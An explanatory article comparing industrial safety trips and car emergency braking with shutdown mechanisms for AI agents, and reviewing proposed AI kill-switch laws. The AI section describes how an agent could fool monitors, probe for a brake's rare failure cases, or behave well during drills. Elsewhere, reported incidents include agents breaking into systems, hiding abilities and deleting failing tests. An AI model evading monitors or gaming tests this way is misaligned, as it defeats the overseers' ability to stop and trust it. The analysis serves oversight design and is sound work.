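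NHTSA had no such figures either. Its analysis assumes that false trips will be as common under the new standard as they are now. The trip rule from the first section shows why that assumption matters. If one false trip in 1,000 caused a rear-end crash costing $50,000, each false trip would cost $50 on average. About 3.6 million extra false trips a year would then cancel the $179 million gain from forbidding light contact. With about 280 million cars and light trucks in America, that is one extra false trip per vehicle every 78 years, too few for drivers to notice. The benefits of the standard as a whole are much less vulnerable, because they would disappear only if every vehicle had one extra false trip about every two years.

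These figures for the cost of a needless stop are invented, and better ones would require records of real events. NHTSA considered requiring cars to store data whenever automatic braking cut their speed by more than 12 miles an hour, but left this out of the standard. Volkswagen had said that judging whether a stop was needed would usually require camera images, which most cars couldn't store. That is a fair point, but even a count of activations would have helped. In November 2026, NHTSA was asking the public for data on false braking.

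### Brakes that nobody tests again

The standard requires a warning light when the automatic emergency braking system stops working or a sensor is blocked, and the car can then be driven without the system. Failing open this way is sensible, provided the car detects the fault. IIHS told NHTSA about two cars that didn't warn their drivers, one with a radar misaligned in a crash and the other with a camera misaligned after a windscreen replacement. Chemical plant engineers would call these dangerous undetected failures.

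A plant would find these faults at its next test, but FMVSS 127 applies only to new cars and doesn't require the brake to be tested again later. If the car's system failed at the same rate as the shutdown system above and nobody tested it during a 12-year life, it would be out of order for about a tenth of that time on average. Garages could reduce that time by checking the sensors' alignment at each service.

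Even a working car brake misses far more of the events it is meant to stop than a plant's safety trip does. IIHS estimates that the systems on the road halve rear-end crashes and prevent about a quarter of crashes with pedestrians. They are still well worth having, because they cost little and serve as a backup to the driver. FMVSS 127 also bans a switch whose only purpose is to turn the brake off, except in police vehicles. Drivers annoyed by false trips therefore can't disconnect the system as the operators in the first section might, so carmakers have a greater duty to keep false trips rare.

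### The rule of three

How much does a clean test record prove? If a brake fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, this is close to:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 300 drills suggested for Control Room came from this rule, which gives a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate after 300 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

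With only a few trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is so high that it is almost useless. The exact limit is 95 per cent after one clean run and still 35 per cent after seven. Carmakers wanted a car to pass if it avoided the dummy in at least five runs out of seven, as in NHTSA's older consumer-rating tests. A car that hit the dummy one time in ten would pass such a test 97 per cent of the time. NHTSA refused, and it may repeat a test as often as it likes and fail the car on a single contact. Even a car that avoids the dummy 99 per cent of the time would have about a 40 per cent chance of hitting it at least once in 50 runs. But the rule gives carmakers a reason to aim well above the minimum.

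Track tests cover far too few miles to measure how often a car brakes needlessly. To show that this happens less than once in 100,000 miles, a tester would need 300,000 ordinary miles without a false trip. The measured approaches in one full set of false-activation tests cover about a quarter of a mile. In ordinary driving, 1,000 cars cover 300,000 miles in about nine days, but those miles only help if the cars record what happens.

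Missed trips are also hard to measure directly at chemical plants. Showing directly that a brake fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000 would take 6,000 demands, or 60,000 years at a plant with one demand a decade. Engineers instead collect failure rates for each type of sensor and valve from many plants and use them to calculate the failure rate of the whole brake. Grid operators can count relay misoperations directly because relays operate so often.

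### What carries over to AI

The industrial plant's principle of keeping the emergency stop separate from the system it stops also applies well to AI. A monitor that runs on the same machines as the agent it watches, with the same passwords, can fail along with the agent or fall under its control. OpenAI's Control Room follows this principle by placing the stop outside the job.

Voting should help too, but probably less than it does in an industrial plant, because two monitors built on the same model are likely to share far more than 5 per cent of their failures. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of problems, together they miss 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but about 5 per cent if they share half their misses. Combining monitors that check different evidence would work better. For example, one could read the agent's reasoning, another could inspect the commands it runs and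 a third could track network traffic. Even a simple network alarm can catch an agent whose written reasoning looks harmless.

Regular live testing is the most useful of the three and the easiest to copy. Software changes so often that the connection between a monitor and a stop could easily break once a year. If the whole chain were tested weekly, the connection's average probability of failure would be about 0.0096, close to that of the plant's single channel with its yearly test. Without the weekly test, nobody would know the connection was broken until an emergency. A company should also test after every software change, since that is when the connection is most likely to break.

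The plant's arithmetic works fairly well for the part of an AI brake that cuts off a job's access to its model, because that is an ordinary engineering task. It works much less well for the detector, because the formula λ*T*/2 assumes that a part is about as likely to fail this month as next month. That is reasonable for a valve in the middle of its life, but a detector can work perfectly on one model and badly on the next. The 300 clean trials that put its failure rate below 1 per cent apply only to the model in those trials. If a company trained a new model every two months and ran ten trials on each, all of them clean, it would have 60 clean results after a year. But unless it could show that the models behave alike, its upper limit on the failure rate for the current model would still be about 26 per cent.

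Trials on one model may not be independent either. A thousand versions of the same staged attack are closer to one trial than to a thousand. CrowdStrike's tests had a similar problem because they all had a wildcard in the same field. Testers should vary the kind of attack and count how many kinds they tried as well as how many trials they ran.

More seriously, an AI agent may adapt its behaviour to the brake, unlike gas, which doesn't seek out a valve that has rusted open. If a brake would fail in one situation in 1,000, a random emergency has a 0.1 per cent chance of being one of those situations, but an agent that can try 500 different situations has about a 39 per cent chance of finding one. An agent might also behave well whenever it suspects a drill, and clean drill results would then be weak evidence of how the brake would perform in a real emergency.

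In 2017, attackers put malicious software on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers' redundant processors compared their programs, found a mismatch and shut the plant down, which led staff to discover the attack. Failure rates for valves and sensors could not have predicted this outcome, because it depended on a mistake by the attackers. A useful test report for an AI detector would therefore include how many attacks it caught, what the attackers tried, how long they had and which model they used.

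## Laws that would require an AI shutdown capability

American lawmakers now want AI companies to have an emergency shutdown, as chemical plants do. Between July and September 2026, members of Congress introduced three bills and California's governor issued an executive order, after AI agents broke into other companies' systems. None of these is known to require an automatic shutdown, and the most detailed bill does not explicitly require testing the shutdown.

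### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the act on 23 July as H.R. 9917. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as posted on Lieu's website, applies to a company that operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product containing one, and offers that technology to others, for example through a hosted service. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

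The revenue condition would exempt a laboratory that had spent $5 billion on a model and sold nothing. It would also exempt a company whose first product became a huge success in January, until the following January. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the act becoming law and every year after that, so it could close these gaps and also widen the law considerably.

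Companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model's inference, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, DHS would have to consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

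DHS could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. It would first have to determine that at least one of these had happened:

- Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage.
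- The system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escaped control, which the act defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Unlike the second ground, the fourth is very easy to meet. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work is pursuing an unintended goal. Read literally, the act would let DHS respond with a shutdown order, provided the order was "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. In practice, much would depend on the official who decided what was proportionate.

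DHS could also issue the order only after an incident "has occurred". If a company found that its model was likely to cause a disaster the next day, but the model had not yet hidden anything or disobeyed anyone, DHS would have no clear power to order a stop.

### Incidents during tests

The act excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion is sensible up to a point, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and a company shouldn't risk a shutdown order for finding it.

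But the Hugging Face breach, which gave the bill its urgency, began in a test. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation" of its models' hacking skills. The act's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so a lawyer for DHS could argue that the exclusion for red-teaming stopped applying once the models got out. A lawyer for the company could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which doesn't require a controlled environment. One of the models was also unreleased, and the act is aimed at technology that a company offers to others. Congress could settle this by stating that an incident counts as soon as its effects leave the test environment.

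### Would anyone have to test the switch?

5 Calls' campaign page *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* says the bill would require companies to submit their systems for testing before deployment. The bill text on Lieu's website does not include this requirement. It requires companies to "maintain" a shutdown capability, and the only check it specifies is that DHS must verify a company's compliance after an order. DHS might be able to add drills in its rules, but without them, a company could use its switch for the first time in a real emergency.

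The penalties don't fill this gap. A company without the required capability would face fines of up to $2 million a day, but a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a software bug made a switch fail during an emergency and engineers fixed it the following week, the company might well owe nothing. This rule could discourage testing, because the 30 days start only when the company discovers the defect, and companies that never test are the least likely to discover one early.

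The timetable is also backwards, because DHS would have to require the capability within 90 days but would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for how to shut a system down.

### The other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sponsors the AI Emergency Button Act, S. 5417, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. Kennedy would let the companies decide whether to press it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. The bill can still go through the ordinary process. Representative Thomas Kean Jr. of New Jersey introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September, Targeted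 News Service reports.

Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September lists a shutoff among the ideas for experts to consider but doesn't require one yet, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026) reports that the order also directs California's Government Operations Agency to speed up recently enacted AI oversight laws. Five days later, Newsom named four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. They will also consider placing independent assessors inside AI companies, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). Such assessors could watch a shutdown drill, which would address the testing problem better than anything in the House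 bill.

Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revives parts of SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill's rule was firmer. Before training a model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down fully, so the bill would have covered research models that the House act may miss.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act, which is already law, regulates AI systems by use instead of size. It lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires developers to design systems for these uses so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The American bill does not require a safe state, though stopping in one matters a great deal for a system that controls a water pump. The EU law also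 requires developers to test high-risk systems before selling them, but it does not require drills of the stop button.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest. The duties don't cover a model that a company is still developing in its own laboratory.

| Measure | Who decides to stop | Automatic trigger | Position in early December 2026 |
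|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company or DHS | Not required | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company, according to Kennedy | None in the sponsors' descriptions | Introduced in both chambers, passed by neither |
| Newsom's order | Undecided | Undecided | Awaiting recommendations |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | Not required | Law, with a delay proposed |

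PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the House bill as in committee. Before Kennedy's attempt, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Congress had no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill or two other AI bills. Any bill this Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### An order can't stop a failure that spreads in seconds

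Under the House act, someone has to notice the incident and tell DHS, which must establish what happened, consult two other officials and send an order, which the company then has to carry out. An hour would be very fast for this process, and the thousand-agent cascade in the first section was over in ten minutes. A company's own staff could press a stop button sooner, but probably still too late.

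These laws would help only indirectly with a fast cascade. An automatic brake needs a working way to stop the model, and a company that had built a shutdown mechanism to satisfy the law could connect a monitor to it. OpenAI's Control Room works like this. But the laws would not require that connection, which is the part that failed at OpenAI in September.

A government's power to order a shutdown makes more sense for slow dangers, particularly when the company doesn't want to stop. If a model has been helping criminals break into banks for several weeks and its developer disputes the evidence, a government order could settle the dispute in a way that an automatic brake inside the company could not, and taking a day to issue it would be reasonable.

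### From a single chip to a network

An official who wants to stop an AI system also has to decide where to do it. Feldgoise, Chavez and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, describe several levels at which a stop can act. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation with technical control of the switch, which may not be the company that made the model. Each also allows narrow and broad stops. These examples show the range:

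| Level | Likely owner | Narrow stop | Broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to the building |
| Model service | AI company | Suspend one account | Stop the model for everyone |
| Agent software | The software's maker or user | Stop one agent | Block every agent that uses the software |
| Network | Internet or cloud provider | Block one address | Disconnect a large group of addresses |

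Broader stops do more harm because they also halt unrelated work on the same equipment. If a runaway job occupies 500 chips in a data centre that has 100,000, cutting the power also stops the 99,500 chips the job isn't using. Under the trip rule in the first section, an official should want much stronger evidence before ordering a broad stop, because a needless one would do more harm. Feldgoise and colleagues accept that a serious enough incident can justify such a stop.

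The right level of shutdown depends on the incident. A criminal who rents a model through its ordinary service is easy to cut off by suspending the account or blocking the address. An agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge is harder to stop because nobody may know which computers it is using, and several owners may have to act together. Suppose copies are running at three cloud companies, and each company independently has a 90 per cent chance of finding and stopping its copy in time. The chance that all three succeed is 73 per cent. A broad stop at one company wouldn't stop the copies at the other two.

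Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to work out where an incident comes from, what the least disruptive effective stop would be, who controls that stop and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. The House act covers the last of these through its audit but leaves the others mostly open. Its orders go to companies that sell access to large models, so it gives DHS no clear power over an internet provider or an independent data centre. A developer also can't stop a model that other people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

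An order to restrict some users' access to an AI model can lead a company to cut off everyone. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of one of them. Anthropic said it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, Roll Call reports. The department lifted the controls later that month.

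### Chips that need permission to run

Hardware could also stop a model whose owner won't cooperate or can't be found. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, and elsewhere have proposed AI chips that work only while they hold a valid digital permission, which an authority would renew regularly and could let expire to stop the chips. Some trains use the same principle, braking automatically if the driver lets go of a pedal. An agent that took over a data centre and blocked every incoming message would also block the renewals, so its chips would stop.

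If the authority withholds renewal, each chip keeps running until its current permission expires. With 24-hour permissions and chips that renew at different times of day, that takes 12 hours on average. Shortening the permission to 35 seconds would stop the chips quickly, but any signal interruption longer than that would also stop every chip.

Even with the 24-hour permission, a six-hour outage of the permission service would stop a quarter of the world's participating chips, whatever they were doing. If chips renewed their permission when half its time was left, they would survive any outage shorter than 12 hours, but a deliberate stop would take 18 hours on average instead of 12. The design that best tolerates outages is therefore too slow to stop a fast cascade, although it could still be valuable against stolen models or an illegal training run that lasts for months.

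In AWS's outage of October 2025, lapsed leases did not stop servers that were already running. A signal failure could be worse, because chips that stopped when their permission lapsed would lose their running work as well. When the signal returned, they would all request permission at once, and the service would need to handle that surge.

Designers could make the chips keep running when the permission signal is lost, but then anyone could defeat the brake by blocking the signal. Slowing the chips instead of stopping them is a better compromise for a short outage. Both designs still depend on a signing key, the secret code that makes a permission valid. A thief who copied the key could keep forbidden chips running indefinitely, and its legitimate holder could switch off chips used by a rival company or a foreign country's hospitals. The House act doesn't require such chips, and making them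 compulsory would be unwise until someone has shown that the permission service can survive its own failures.

### The case for these laws

Supporters mainly argue that companies shouldn't be able to sell a powerful system they can't turn off. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut their systems down. The failure of OpenAI's automatic stop in September strengthens his point, because if it could happen to one of the best-funded laboratories, it could probably happen to others.

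Lieu also wants a clear legal process. Without one, a government facing an emergency would have to improvise with powers meant for other purposes, as the Commerce Department did with export controls. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said on 6 August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year because advanced models were already hacking companies. Moran presents the bill as a modest measure that lets AI keep advancing.

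### Who should be able to order a stop?

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Klaassen and Frazier object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a stop, what it would cover and when it would be justified. This criticism fits Newsom's order, which leaves all three questions to his advisers, better than it fits the House act. The act names the official and lists the grounds for a stop, though its definition of lost control is far too loose.

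In the Senate, Paul objected to the bill's breadth. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. Writing thresholds into the law would address Paul's concern better. Bhargava, interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, says the House act's thresholds are so high that few companies will reach them, which should reassure ordinary businesses that use AI.

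But those businesses could still lose a service they depend on. If a hospital's prescription software runs on a large company's model, an order to that company would stop the software even though the hospital is exempt. The act requires companies to warn users of an order where practicable, and DHS must consider backup systems when it writes the rules. Neither requirement helps a hospital that has no backup when the order arrives. Some companies already write shutdown terms into their contracts with AI suppliers, according to TechTarget. A customer with a critical service should probably also arrange a second model and practise switching to it.

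A government could also misuse the power, for instance by shutting down a company that had annoyed the president. The act provides some protection, since DHS must report each order to Congress and the company can go to a federal appeals court. But this protection is slow, because a company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, DHS has five more days to answer, and the order stays in force meanwhile. A week of complete shutdown would cost a company earning $30 billion a year about $575 million in revenue. Orders could reasonably take effect at once but expire after two or three days unless a judge extended them.

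The opposite danger is that nobody presses the switch. DW points out that even with the act in force, a stop would rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Suppose a day's shutdown costs a company $80 million and, if the danger is real, prevents $10 billion of harm, of which the company would have had to pay for only $500 million. By the trip rule, and ignoring customers' losses, stopping is worthwhile for society once the chance of danger is above 0.8 per cent, but for the company only once it is above about 14 per cent.

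Kennedy's approach leaves this incentive unchanged. The House act partly corrects it, because DHS could order a stop that the company didn't want, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing. The maximum fine would be severe for a company near the $500 million revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day. The company earning $30 billion would lose about $82 million each day it obeyed a complete shutdown order, so paying the fine would be cheaper until a court intervened. A fine set as a share of revenue would treat both companies more evenly.

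An automatic trigger would also make a company's revenue less likely to influence the decision to shut down, because the company would choose the threshold in advance instead of during a crisis. A regulator could then inspect the threshold. DW mentions concerns that a model might become sophisticated enough to bypass a kill switch. A statute cannot rule that out, but it could require companies to have their strongest models attack the switch before an emergency.

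### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial regulators have required automatic controls for years, but the best-known failure under their rules shows how little a written requirement can achieve by itself. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm explains what went wrong.

Knight was installing new trading software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an abandoned function, which was still on the eighth server. The function was meant to break a customer's order into small pieces and stop when it had bought or sold enough. But Knight had moved the code that kept count elsewhere years earlier and never retested the function, so it kept sending orders for customers even after their requests had been filled. From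 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run the old function too.

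Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that would block orders. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion. At the average rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Staff spent most of an hour looking for the cause, but a working automatic brake on that account could have kept the loss very small.

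### Automatic controls that the law already requires

The SEC's market access rule was already in force. Since 2011, it has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that automatically reject orders if they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if their price or size looks wrong. Brokers must review the controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them. Knight was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule, with a $12 million penalty. The rule's requirement was sound, but nobody had checked that Knight's limit could block an order.

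The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018, are more specific. A trading firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders. It must also have automatic limits on the price, value and number of orders. One limit caps how many times a trading program can repeat its strategy. Once the program reaches that cap, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated person turns it back on. Knight's old function would have quickly reached such a limit. The firm's monitoring must also raise alerts within five seconds of a problem.

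The EU also requires firms to test a trading program in an environment separate from the live market, then introduce it with limits on what it may trade. Each year they must review their systems and run a stress test with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. These rules are much closer to the chemical plant's approach than anything in the American AI bills. Firms must test without waiting for an official to notice a problem, and inspectors have something definite to check.

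Lawmakers could copy parts of this for AI without solving the harder problem of detecting bad intentions. An AI company can count the agents a job has started, the money it has spent and the outside computers it has contacted, just as a trading firm can count its orders. A law could require an automatic limit on each, a named person to lift it, and regular drills whose results a regulator can inspect. These limits would miss an agent that did something terrible in very few actions. They would still catch many runaway loops within seconds, and a false alarm would stop one job instead of a whole model.
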